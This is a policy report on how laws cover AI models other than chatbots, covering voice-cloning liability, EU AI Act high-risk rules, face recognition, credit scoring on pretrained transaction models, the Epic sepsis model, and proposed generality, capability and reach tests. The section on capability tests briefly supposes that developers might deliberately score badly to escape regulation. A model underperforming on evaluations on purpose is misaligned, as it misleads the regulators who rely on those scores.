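In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the state's primary. Steven Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording with ElevenLabs. Weeks later, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls. Callers who use one in an automated call generally need the recipient's prior consent, and recipients can sue for at least $500 a call.

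The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for disguising the number the calls came from, rather than for using an AI voice, because the calls predated the ruling on AI voices. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, paid $1 million. In 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges that included voter suppression. The ruling on AI voices puts no duty on companies that make cloning tools.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, lets people sue over unauthorised imitations of their voice. It also covers anyone who supplies a tool whose main purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill reintroduced in April 2025, would create a similar right nationwide. A general cloning service could argue that neither measure covers it because its main purpose is narration or dubbing.

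A long-standing New York civil rights law forbids using a person's voice commercially without written consent. In 2025 a federal judge let two voice actors pursue a claim under the law against Lovo, which they accuse of selling clones of their voices. The law could apply to Lovo because it allegedly sold the voices itself. It would be harder to apply to a service that only processed a sample that a customer uploaded.

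Privacy law applies to developers more directly. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before they collect a "voiceprint", and people can sue if they don't. The statute doesn't define the word, so a court would have to decide whether it covers the list of numbers that a cloning system uses to represent a voice. In the EU and the UK, a company needs a legal basis to train on recordings of identifiable people or to clone their voices. The stricter rules for biometric data apply only if the company uses the data to identify someone, which voice cloning doesn't do.

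| Rule | Person who uses the clone | Company that makes the tool |
|---|---|---|
| FCC ruling, 2024 | Needs the consent of the person called | No duty |
| Fraud law | Liable | Liable only if it knowingly takes part |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Liable for unauthorised use | Liable if unauthorised copies are the tool's main purpose |
| New York civil rights law | Liable for commercial use without consent | Liable if it sells the voice itself |
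| Illinois biometric law | Rarely relevant | Arguably needs written consent |
| EU data protection law | Needs a legal basis, unless the use is purely private | Needs a legal basis for training; less clear for samples that customers upload |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Must disclose deepfakes, unless acting privately | Must mark the audio if it runs the service |

The EU's ban on sexual deepfakes also covers audio, and under it a general-purpose tool can be illegal if misuse is foreseeable and the safeguards are inadequate. None of the rules in the table applies that test to voice fraud. The Federal Trade Commission proposed a similar test in 2024, which would make companies liable for supplying tools that they know, or have reason to know, others will use for illegal impersonation. The impersonation rule that took effect that April does not include this proposal and covers only people who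 pose as a business or a government body. Consumer Reports argues that products with minimal safeguards may already break consumer protection law, but a regulator would have to bring a case to establish whether a tick-box is an adequate safeguard.

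## Who oversees models that classify, rank and predict?

Lawmakers regulate models that classify, rank and predict mainly by how they are used. A bank that refuses a loan, a hospital that acts on an alert and a platform that ranks posts in a feed all have legal duties, while whoever trained the model usually has few. This made sense when each organisation built or bought a model for one job. Developers now train a single predictive model on billions of payments or medical events and adapt it to many jobs, so it is unclear who is responsible for some duties.

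### The EU's high-risk route

Under the AI Act, a predictive system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside check before sale. Many medical devices fall into this group. A system can also be high-risk because its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

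The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the list of uses within each of these areas as exhaustive, so working in one of the areas is not enough to make a system high-risk. The list includes pricing health insurance, for example, but not pricing car insurance. The Commission can add uses through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

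A system's intended purpose is the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider therefore has some control over how its system is classified, which the draft tries to limit. If a provider markets a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as intended. Excluding a use in the terms of service does not help if the advertising promotes it.

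A provider can exempt a listed system that does only a minor task, such as preparing files for a human assessor, unless the system profiles people. Profiling means automatically evaluating things like a person's finances, health or behaviour, which most predictions about individuals do. Adding a human reviewer doesn't change the classification. Under the draft, according to Mondaq, pointing a reviewer to relevant data can be preparatory, but a specific recommendation plays a decisive role.

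Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) reports that the draft is not binding and that the consultation on it closed on 23 July 2026.

The provider of a high-risk system has to:

- identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life;
- use relevant and representative training and test data, and look for biases in them;
- keep technical documentation and make the system log its operation;
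- give users instructions and design the system so that people can oversee it;
- reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- check that the system conforms to these rules before release, then monitor it and report serious incidents.

Those who use the system, called deployers in the Act, have lighter duties, such as following the instructions and arranging oversight. Under *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a company that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before using it.

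### The delay and who escapes it altogether

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Legislators blamed late technical standards and national authorities that were not ready.

The same regulation confirms a grace period that may matter more than the delay. A system already on the market or in use on the starting date stays outside the high-risk rules until its provider significantly changes its design. A lender that starts using a credit score in November 2027 could keep using it for years without meeting any of the requirements above. The grace period covers the type of system, so a supplier can keep selling new copies if the design is not significantly changed. Systems intended for public authorities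 must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

The Omnibus also narrowed the product route. Software that only helps users or improves performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

### Face recognition and surveillance cameras

A face-recognition model is an encoder trained to give pictures of the same person similar lists of numbers. Software compares a new list with stored ones and reports a match when the similarity passes a threshold. Checking a traveller against their own passport photograph is called verification, while searching a watchlist for everyone who walks past a camera is called identification.

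The AI Act leaves verification off the high-risk list but regulates identification much more strictly. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using live biometric identification in public places, except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in serious crimes. National law must permit the exception, and a court or independent authority must authorise each use, although police can begin before getting authorisation in an emergency.

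The Act also bans building face databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras, and using biometric data to infer a person's race, religion, politics or sexual orientation. It bans predicting, solely from profiling or personality traits, that someone will commit a crime.

Searching recorded footage for a face is legal but high-risk, and so is live identification by a private company such as a shop. The high-risk duties for both do not apply until December 2027, though data protection law already restricts them. Biometric systems are the only Annex III systems that may need an outside body to check them. Providers of all the others, including credit scoring systems, assess their own systems.

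The law firm Covington notes a separate duty to inform people exposed to software that sorts them by biometric data. That duty has applied since August 2026.

The focus on use makes sense here, because how dangerous a model is depends partly on how the police set it up. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the facial recognition system used by London's police in 2023. With a watchlist of 10,000 faces and the recommended threshold, it measured roughly one false match per 6,000 passers-by. At lower thresholds, the system wrongly matched Black people more often than others.

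Rules about biometrics don't cover all surveillance. Software that searches a city's cameras for a man in a red jacket with a rucksack can follow him from street to street by his clothes rather than his body. A general vision encoder such as DINOv3 could support that search without being retrained.

### Recommenders

The European Parliament's 2023 position on the AI Act put the recommender systems of very large social media platforms on the high-risk list. Negotiators later removed them from the list, so the main EU rules on social media feeds are in the Digital Services Act (DSA).

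Online platforms above a small size must explain in their terms the main factors their recommenders use and any options users have for changing them. Very large platforms must offer at least one version of the feed that does not rely on profiling. Their yearly risk assessments must consider how the recommender's design affects, for example, illegal content, elections and minors. They must also pay for an independent audit and give approved researchers access to data.

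Under the Omnibus, the Commission looks first at these DSA assessments when a platform embeds other AI in its service, though the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act. This avoids parallel reviews of the same feed, but it relies on the platform to identify its own risks, and none of X's three reports assessed Grok.

The DSA doesn't require platforms to show that their rankings treat people equally, whereas the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias. Smaller platforms need only disclose the main factors behind their rankings. A streaming service that recommends films from its own licensed catalogue isn't an online platform under the DSA, because it doesn't host users' content. China's rules, by contrast, cover personalised ranking by online services in general.

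### The SCHUFA ruling

Data protection law gave Europeans rights over automated decisions before the AI Act existed. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows companies to make fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. The company generally has to let the person ask for human review and contest the result.

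A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, how it had scored her. SCHUFA argued that the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions did not apply to it, because it only calculated a score and the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court was worried that if only the lender were responsible, the applicant would have no rights against the agency, the only company that could explain the score.

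In a 2025 case about a woman refused a contract by a mobile phone company, the court added that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data led to the result. A company that claims trade secrecy has to give the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. EU countries also had to apply a new consumer credit directive from 20 November 2026. It lets borrowers ask for human intervention after an automated credit assessment and bars lenders from using sensitive data, such as health or religion, in the assessment.

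### American credit and employment law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination based on race, sex, age and several other characteristics in all lending. A lender that refuses an application must give the specific main reasons on request, however complicated its model is. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, people can dispute wrong information in a credit report, and the credit reporting agency must investigate and correct it.

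These laws apply to both small statistical formulas and billion-parameter models, but federal enforcement has weakened. A model that is not given an applicant's race can still reject Black applicants more often because it relies on something correlated with race. Lawyers call this disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to give such cases low priority, and that November the federal consumer finance regulator proposed removing the concept from its credit rules. Some states still pursue these cases. Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement in 2025 with Earnest, a student lender, partly over the way its models treated Black and Hispanic applicants.

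A hiring case could extend liability to software suppliers. In 2024 a federal judge allowed a rejected applicant's lawsuit against Workday, whose software screens candidates, to proceed on the theory that the company acted as an agent of the employers. The ruling did not decide whether Workday discriminated, which the company denies. The theory is also harder to apply to a company that only supplies a pretrained model than to one that screens applicants.

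Colorado had planned a more direct rule. Its 2024 act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and deployers to assess the systems' impact every year, but the state never applied it. Its replacement, SB 26-189, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

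Colorado's new law covers technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision about someone. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) stresses that the law removes the duty to prevent discrimination. The remaining rules cover transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* adds that companies that build the systems keep some disclosure duties, and that only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Colorado will therefore rely on older discrimination law to determine whether automated decisions are fair.

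### One pretrained model, many predictions

All of these rules apply to particular decisions or products. Meanwhile, developers of predictive models have adopted the approach that made language models flexible, which is to train a model once on broad data and then adapt it.

Meta's advertising system is one of the largest examples. *External Large Foundation Model* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a "teacher" model, designed for scales of trillions of parameters, that is too slow to choose advertisements while someone waits. Instead, many smaller models learn from its predictions on the training data, and each ranks advertisements for its own part of the service. The teacher serves many products but essentially only predicts how people will respond to an advertisement, so it is reusable without being very general. An auditor who examined only one of the smaller models could miss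 a bias that all of them had learned from the teacher.

Visa trained *TransactionGPT* (2025) on billions of card transactions. The model learns to continue a customer's sequence of payments, much as a language model continues a sentence, and Visa reports that it beat a production model at classifying transactions. TransactionGPT can support several tasks, but all of them concern payments.

The health-records company Epic took a similar approach in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler and colleagues, 2025). The team converted the records of 118 million patients into 115 billion events, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and test results, and trained models of up to a billion parameters to predict the next event. To estimate a patient's risk, the model generates many possible futures from their history. If a heart attack within a year appears in 12 of 100 futures, the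 estimated risk is 12%. Without further training, the model generally matched or beat specialised models on 78 tasks, including forecasting disease and hospital stays.

Epic's model is fairly general within medicine, but it is limited to what hospitals record in coded form, and its developer ran the tests. Training it also took little computing. The Commission's formula for language models gives about 9 × 10^20 FLOP for one pass through the model's 151 billion tokens of training data, less than a hundredth of the Commission's 10^23 threshold.

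Models for tables and time series cover the widest range of subjects, though their tasks are narrow. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes the version of TabPFN that works on tables of up to about 10,000 rows. Its developers trained it on about 130 million artificial datasets, none about real people. It handles each new table without changing its parameters. Amazon's *Chronos-2* (2025) does something comparable for forecasts of time series, such as electricity demand or shop sales.

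Transaction models, like other predictive models, do not meet the Commission's criterion for a general-purpose model, so in practice the law applies to each use separately. The Commission's draft would treat some uses of the same transaction model differently from others.

| Use | High-risk under the draft? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a mortgage applicant | Yes | Decides access to an essential service |
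| Scoring someone for a holiday loan | No | The draft counts this as non-essential |
| Detecting financial fraud | No | Express exception |
| Setting an interest rate from another system's credit score | No | Pricing alone |
| Watching existing borrowers for signs of default | No | Internal monitoring after the loan |
| Pricing life insurance | Yes | Listed use |
| Scoring a company on its accounts | No | Doesn't evaluate a person |

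Some of these distinctions are easy to defend, since a refused mortgage harms someone more than a refused holiday loan. The fraud exception is harder to defend because a fraud detector stays outside the high-risk category even if a lender uses its output in a credit assessment. A false suspicion of fraud could therefore contribute to a refusal, even though the detector doesn't have to meet the high-risk requirements.

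### What happened with the Epic sepsis model

Many organisations can adopt a predictive model before outsiders test it. Hundreds of American hospitals had Epic's earlier model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

A study at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays, and patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. The model scored 0.63, where 0.5 is chance, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the alert threshold studied, it missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%. It raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

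Epic objected that hospitals have to tune the model before using it. That may explain some of the result, and results from one hospital system can't show how the model performed everywhere. Still, a hospital needed its own data and a research team to discover the problem, and most hospitals don't have a research team. Epic later released a revised version.

American regulators responded with something close to a disclosure rule for individual models. Since January 2025, makers of certified health-record software have had to give hospitals 31 pieces of information about the predictive tools they supply, including details of the training data and any outside validation. The rule applies only to this software, so it does not give banks or employers the same information about the models they use. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing the requirement.

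### A bank's credit score on a supplier's model

Suppose a European bank pays a technology company for a model pretrained on billions of card payments. The model turns a customer's past year of transactions into a list of 500 numbers. The bank uses its own past loans to train a small add-on that turns those numbers into a probability of repayment, and it refuses mortgages to applicants whose probability is below a cut-off. It starts in 2028, after the high-risk rules begin to apply.

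The bank is the provider of a high-risk system, because it developed the score and uses it under its own name. Splitting the system between two companies does not change its status, since the European Commission assesses connected components as a whole. The supplier is probably not a provider, because it sold a component. If it instead sold a finished scoring system and advertised it for any financial purpose, it could be a provider too.

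The bank can document its own loan records fully. It must also explain in its technical file how it used a third party's pretrained model, but it never saw the billions of payments used to pretrain that model. It is unclear whether the Act's data-quality standards apply to those payments, because the standards cover data used to develop a high-risk system, and the supplier gathered the payments before this system existed.

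**Bias.** The bank must test its score for bias. If it refuses 18% of reliable payers who regularly send money abroad and 9% of other reliable payers, the score could disadvantage immigrants. The cause might be the bank's loan records, or the supplier's data might include too few such customers for the model to represent them well. The bank can adjust the add-on or the cut-off, but it needs the supplier's help to find out which explanation is right. The European Union now allows developers of other models to use sensitive personal data to look for bias, under strict conditions, but states that this doesn't oblige them to look.

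Sensitive data is also hard to exclude. Payments to a clinic or a church can reveal someone's health or religion, which lenders are not allowed to use in a credit assessment. The bank can delete those payments from its own records, but it cannot easily check whether the pretrained model has learned to infer the same things from other purchases.

If a customer's record contains a payment she never made, she can require the bank to correct it and can contest the decision. If the error is in the model, only the supplier can fix it. The SCHUFA ruling probably doesn't help her against the supplier, because SCHUFA produced a probability that lenders relied on, whereas this supplier produced 500 numbers that mean nothing until the bank interprets them. The court's concern still applies, since the bank that refused her can't fully explain the refusal.

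An American bank would face the same difficulty when it had to give specific reasons for refusing her. No one could understand or dispute "Number 317 was too low", so the bank would have to trace the result back to her actual payments.

| Task | Who has the duty in the EU |
|---|---|
| Document the bank's loan records | The bank |
| Document the pretraining data | The bank, as far as the supplier informs it |
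| Test the finished score for bias | The bank |
| Test the pretrained model for bias | Nobody |
| Correct a customer's record | The bank |
| Repair the pretrained model | Nobody, unless the contract requires it |

### How far Article 25 closes the gap

Article 25(4) of the AI Act covers this kind of relationship by requiring a written agreement between providers of high-risk systems and their component suppliers. Under the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the agreement must cover information, technical access and other help. The Omnibus added AI models to the things a supplier might provide and made breaches subject to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for large companies.

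So the supplier can't simply refuse to discuss its model, and the bank has a legal basis for asking what data the supplier used and how it tested for errors. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, suggests that the answer could include the type and general content of the data, quality checks, known gaps, the results of any bias assessments, and changes in performance across contexts. It also suggests that suppliers report serious incidents found in other customers' systems, which would help if two banks noticed the same fault.

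The article doesn't require suppliers to create information that doesn't exist. A supplier that has never tested its model for bias has no results to share, and "other assistance" is a vague basis for making it run a test, let alone retrain the model for one customer. Schnurr would tie every request to a specific legal duty of the provider and allow more demanding requests where the component has more influence on the system's risks. By that standard the bank could ask for a lot, since the transaction model supplies most of the customer information behind the score.

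Trade secrets set another limit. A supplier may not want to reveal where its data came from or how well its model performs. One solution is to give sensitive material to a regulator or trusted third party, but Schnurr points out that the article itself provides no basis for either arrangement, because the supplier's duty is to the customer.

It's also uncertain whether a supplier can avoid the duty by forbidding high-risk uses. Article 25(2), which applies when someone turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, lets the original provider opt out this way. It also lists what the provider must otherwise hand over, including known limitations and failure modes. Article 25(4) has neither the opt-out nor the list. Schnurr argues that suppliers should be able to exclude high-risk uses, provided they don't knowingly accept them anyway. He worries that unclear or excessive duties would make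 suppliers withdraw from fields such as medicine. Members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, some of which supply such components, gave CERRE support or input for the series, though CERRE says they bear no responsibility for the paper.

His concern is reasonable for a web service that someone's software happens to call. It is much weaker for a company that sells transaction models to banks, because the company should expect some banks to use the models to assess credit.

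Longer supply chains make the duty harder to apply. If the supplier had built its model on another company's encoder, the bank might not know that the other company existed. Schnurr proposes that each company obtain information from the one directly above it in the chain, but he acknowledges that Article 25(4) barely covers the earlier links. And if the supplier had released its model free under an open-source licence, it would have no duty to the bank under the article, just as OpenAI has none to companies that build on Whisper.

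Article 25 belongs to the high-risk chapter, so its duties start on the same delayed dates. Until December 2027, a lender depends on whatever it can negotiate with its supplier. The AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms, and the European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on the article. Either could list bias tests among the help a supplier should give, which would make it harder for suppliers to sell lenders a model they haven't tested for bias.

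## What would a technology-neutral rule require?

A technology-neutral rule covers a model because of what it does or the harm it can cause, whatever technique or kind of data it uses. For large models, such a rule would need a way to judge generality without relying on language, and triggers other than training compute. It would also need duties that fit the hazard and a way to pass information from a model's supplier to its users. Researchers have worked out some of these parts in detail, though mostly with language models in mind. The main rival proposal is to regulate uses and leave models largely unregulated.

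### What lawyers mean by neutrality

"Technology-neutral" has been a stock phrase in computer and telecommunications policy for decades, but people use it to mean different things. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, set out to separate these meanings. Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, noted that advocates use the term "in a number of divergent senses" and questioned whether neutrality achieves what legislators want.

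Technology neutrality has three senses that matter for AI. It can mean that a law regulates an activity or its consequences and leaves the technical method open, which is how Wang and colleagues use the term. It can mean that a law doesn't favour one technology over another that does the same job. Or it can mean that legislators describe general characteristics so that the law will also cover inventions they can't yet imagine.

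A rule can be neutral in its wording but not in its application. A compute threshold mentions no modality, but in practice it covers mostly language models because developers use most of their compute on them. The EU defines a general-purpose model in general terms, but the European Commission's test for applying that definition names particular outputs.

The known drawback of neutral drafting is vagueness. *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015) compares a rule that requires companies to install a certain component with a performance standard, which sets a result and lets companies choose the method. Any company can understand the first kind of rule, but a performance standard can leave companies, especially small ones, unsure which technology would be good enough. Some regulators therefore publish examples of technologies that comply.

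The Commission's test does a similar job for the EU's definition, since a developer can quickly check its training compute and its model's outputs. But companies may treat the examples as the whole rule, as the developer of an image encoder easily could.

Technology-neutral drafting may not make laws last longer. Greenberg's *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (2016) studies American copyright law, which Congress has built around neutral default rules for four decades but has still had to revise repeatedly. He calls the technique "suboptimal and often self-defeating". Copyright is only one field, so his findings are a reason for caution but don't prove that neutral drafting fails elsewhere.

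Wang and colleagues add in a footnote that the problem of covering too much or too little has more to do with fixed rules than with neutrality. Any fixed number puts some cases on the wrong side, even in a technology-neutral rule such as the EU's threshold of 45 million monthly users for very large platforms. A standard such as "adequate safeguards" fits individual cases better, but companies can't easily predict how a regulator will apply it.

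### Testing generality without language

In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's science service, published six studies by outside experts on how to assess general-purpose models. It expects them to inform policy under the AI Act, but they give the experts' opinions and do not bind the Commission. One study covers compute thresholds, and three others propose measures of generality, capability and reach.

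Since the AI Act doesn't explain how to count "distinct tasks", Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, count mental abilities instead. They start from a list of 14 abilities that earlier researchers adapted from a standard theory of human intelligence. It includes memory, navigation, and visual and auditory processing. They keep four as the minimum for a general-purpose model:

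- attention and search, which means finding the relevant items in a stream of information;
- comprehension and expression, which means extracting meaning from language or another representation and expressing ideas;
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, which includes generalising from examples and learning from instructions;
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

An evaluator would first exclude any model that can't take instructions for flexible tasks. The instructions can be text, speech or a few worked examples.

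The evaluator then tests the model in the modality it was built for. The recommended question bank, ADeLe, has more than 16,000 questions from existing tests. A language model used written criteria to rate each question for how much of each ability it requires. A model's score for an ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. When scoring reasoning at a given level, the evaluator leaves out questions that require any other ability at a higher level, so a model doesn't lose marks for reasoning because a question was hard to read.

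Burden and colleagues want to tie the levels to human performance, so that about one person in 1,000 could answer a question at level 3. Checking level 5 directly would take around 100,000 participants, so they suggest extrapolating from easier questions.

The last step combines the four scores, either by averaging them or by requiring a minimum score in, for example, three of the four abilities. The paper leaves the threshold to the authorities but shows how different choices would affect 15 language models.

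| Language model | Average score | General-purpose at a threshold of 3? | At a threshold of 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | No | No |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.73 | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | Yes | No |
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters, trained on output from DeepSeek's R1 | 4.13 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | Yes | Yes |

They describe a threshold of 4 as matching what experts would intuitively call general-purpose and give GPT-4o as an example, although its average score in their own results is just below that. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a close relative of the model that powered ChatGPT at its launch, meets neither threshold. Under either one, a law that legislators rewrote because of ChatGPT would not cover a model much like the one ChatGPT launched with. The framework measures how well a model performs at least as much as how wide a range of tasks it can do, so a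 high threshold would exempt weaker models that are still very versatile.

All 15 are language models tested on written questions, so it is not immediately clear how an image generator or a model for tabular data would perform. Burden and colleagues list images, audio and tabular data among their modalities, and say that models with different outputs can show the same ability.

An image generator could be scored on comprehension and arithmetic. An evaluator might ask it to draw a clock showing the time forty minutes after ten to four, and a picture of a clock at half past four would be evidence of both. But somebody would have to write thousands of such questions and decide how to compare the answers with human ones, since many people who know the right time can't draw a good clock. The test would also fail to measure what makes the model risky, because an older generator that draws clocks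 badly may still produce convincing photographs of real people.

TabPFN, the model for tables, comes closer, because predicting from rows with known outcomes arguably counts as learning from worked examples. It might score on learning and perhaps on quantitative reasoning, but it has no obvious way to show comprehension or expression. It could qualify if the law required two of the four abilities, an option Burden and colleagues mention, but not if the law required three.

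Meta's image encoder DINOv3 can't take instructions, so an evaluator would exclude it at the start unless its add-ons counted as part of the model. Burden and colleagues leave policymakers to decide whether add-ons count. They note that a language model without an interface is an "inert matrix", and much the same is true of an encoder without an add-on. With a small add-on trained on a few labelled pictures, DINOv3 could be said to learn from demonstrations, but it would still struggle to pass in three abilities.

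The framework excludes transcribers, film recommenders and weather models at the start because nobody can redirect them to a new task. The Commission also excludes such models, but the framework does so with a test that names no modality. Its choice of four abilities is less neutral, because it suits models that reason in words. Visual and auditory processing are on the longer list of abilities but not among the four. Burden and colleagues accept that a different selection "may be defensible".

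### Measuring capability from test scores

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests using benchmark scores alongside compute to identify models with systemic risk, the more strictly regulated class. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models. In a trial with 33 models and four tests, that sum captured 69% of the variation.

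To calculate a model's score, an evaluator multiplies the model's result on each of the four tests by that test's weight, adds the products and subtracts 5.25. The table shows this calculation for GPT-4o.

| Test | What it contains | Weight | GPT-4o's result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 2.60 | 73.5% | 1.91 |
| GPQA-diamond | Questions that can take an expert more than half an hour | 3.27 | 43.9% | 1.44 |
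| MATH-level-5 | Hard mathematics problems | 2.30 | 47.6% | 1.09 |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 1.98 | 90.2% | 1.79 |

The products add up to 6.23, so GPT-4o scores about 0.98.

Hobbhahn and colleagues give GPT-4o a score of 0.99, which they calculated before rounding the weights for display. They use this score as an illustrative threshold, so any model scoring at least that high would have "high-impact capabilities". They say that by July 2025, OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic reference model.

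To save money, a developer would test its model in stages and stop once it did badly. Testing would end if the model scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro, or if it then scored below 40% on GPQA-diamond and below 45% on MATH-level-5. Only the remaining models would take two expensive tests of how well a model writes software and trains other models as an agent. These cut-offs are also illustrative.

An image generator that can't write text would get nothing right on any of the four tests and score −5.25, while the lowest of the 33 language models scored −3.96. A voice cloner, a recommender and a protein model would do no better. They would all fail MMLU-Pro, and the regulator would learn nothing about them.

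A regulator could build a separate set of tests for each field. Hobbhahn and colleagues concede that tests must suit the field when they warn that coding tests are no use for measuring capability in biology. For images, the tests might measure how closely a picture follows the prompt, how realistic it looks, and how well the model copies a real face. Hobbhahn and colleagues also want tests that the field already accepts, that the best models haven't mastered, and that cost no more than about $1,000 to run. Those criteria would be hard to meet, since leading image and video generators have no agreed tests.

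Developers might also try to score badly to avoid regulation. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to discourage this, since a low score makes a model look bad to customers. The same reasoning would apply to tests of realism in images, but not to a test of how easily a generator copies a stranger's face, because a low score on that test would be good publicity.

The trial also shows how fragile scores can be. DeepSeek's R1, a strong reasoning model, came close to last because it kept reaching its text limit before answering. Tests also become outdated quickly, and Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend reviewing the set every six months. One of the six tests they proposed was SWE-bench Verified, which measures coding ability. By February 2026, OpenAI was saying that it no longer did so usefully.

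### Counting the people a model reaches

Reach is easier to apply beyond language models, because a count of users doesn't depend on what the model produces. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. It proposes counting everyone who sends the model more than a set number of requests in a month, to exclude people who try it only once.

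Companies that offer models to at least several thousand users would report monthly user figures for each model. Röttger and colleagues expect this to involve hundreds of companies. The authority would add up each model's figures across companies and start to count reach as a risk factor when a model had millions of users. Where an app calls another company's model over the internet, the app's owner would report its own users, because the model's supplier might otherwise count a million people as one customer.

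Surveys don't work as a measure of how much a model is used, because people often don't know which model they are using. Downloads, news coverage and search traffic measure popularity, which can be quite different from use.

They favour counting users because small effects add up. A model that slightly favours one political view has little effect on any one user but may shift opinion if millions of people consult it, even if the model is far from the frontier. They think such harm is less severe than a catastrophe but "almost certainly" happening already. All their examples are language models, but the reasoning also applies to an image generator that nearly always draws engineers as men.

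An image tool therefore counts, but a recommender doesn't. Röttger and colleagues treat people who scroll through a feed as indirectly exposed, along with people whose email a spam filter sorts or who see a generated picture in an advertisement. They argue that if exposure counted, the major models would reach every internet user and the number would be useless.

That is a good reason to leave out the advertisement, but a weaker one to leave out the feed. Their concern is that models shape what information people see, and recommenders do this constantly. A law could count the people for whom a model produces an individual result, such as a personal ranking or a credit score. That number is finite, and platforms and banks already know it. The drawback is that such a law would overlap with existing law on platforms and lending.

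Measuring reach by the number of users also misses suppliers with few customers. An encoder inside forty kinds of medical scanner might have forty direct users, all of them manufacturers. Röttger and colleagues recognise that reach could also be judged by use in critical settings such as hospitals, but leave this out of their proposal. They also apply the user count only to models that are already general-purpose, so on its own it wouldn't bring a narrow model into the AI Act.

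### Matching duties to the hazard

A law's trigger determines which models it covers, but its duties must also suit the harm. Röttger and colleagues consider some of the EU's duties for systemic-risk models, such as attack testing and protection against theft, relevant mainly to dangerous capabilities, whereas the general duties to assess and document risk would also work for bias in a popular model.

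The Joint Research Centre's *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* proposes combining a trigger based on capability tests with one based on safety tests. For non-language models, the safety trigger is probably more useful, because a test of whether an image generator will undress a person in a photograph is relevant to its risk even if the model can't do arithmetic.

For the model families in earlier sections, duties that fit might look like this.

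| Hazard | A duty that would help | A duty that would do little |
|---|---|---|
| A transcriber invents sentences | Publish error rates for silence, noise and disordered speech | Label the transcript as AI-generated |
| A fraudster clones a stranger's voice | Check that the speaker consented | Publish a summary of the training data |
| A user undresses someone in a photograph | Build in refusals and filters, and test them before launch | Watermark the picture |
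| A feed pushes harmful posts at teenagers | Assess each major change to the ranking | Report training compute |
| A protein model helps design a toxin | Leave dangerous sequences out of training, and have experts test the result | Count the users |
| A flaw in an encoder spreads to many products | Tell every customer about known faults | Test a single finished product |

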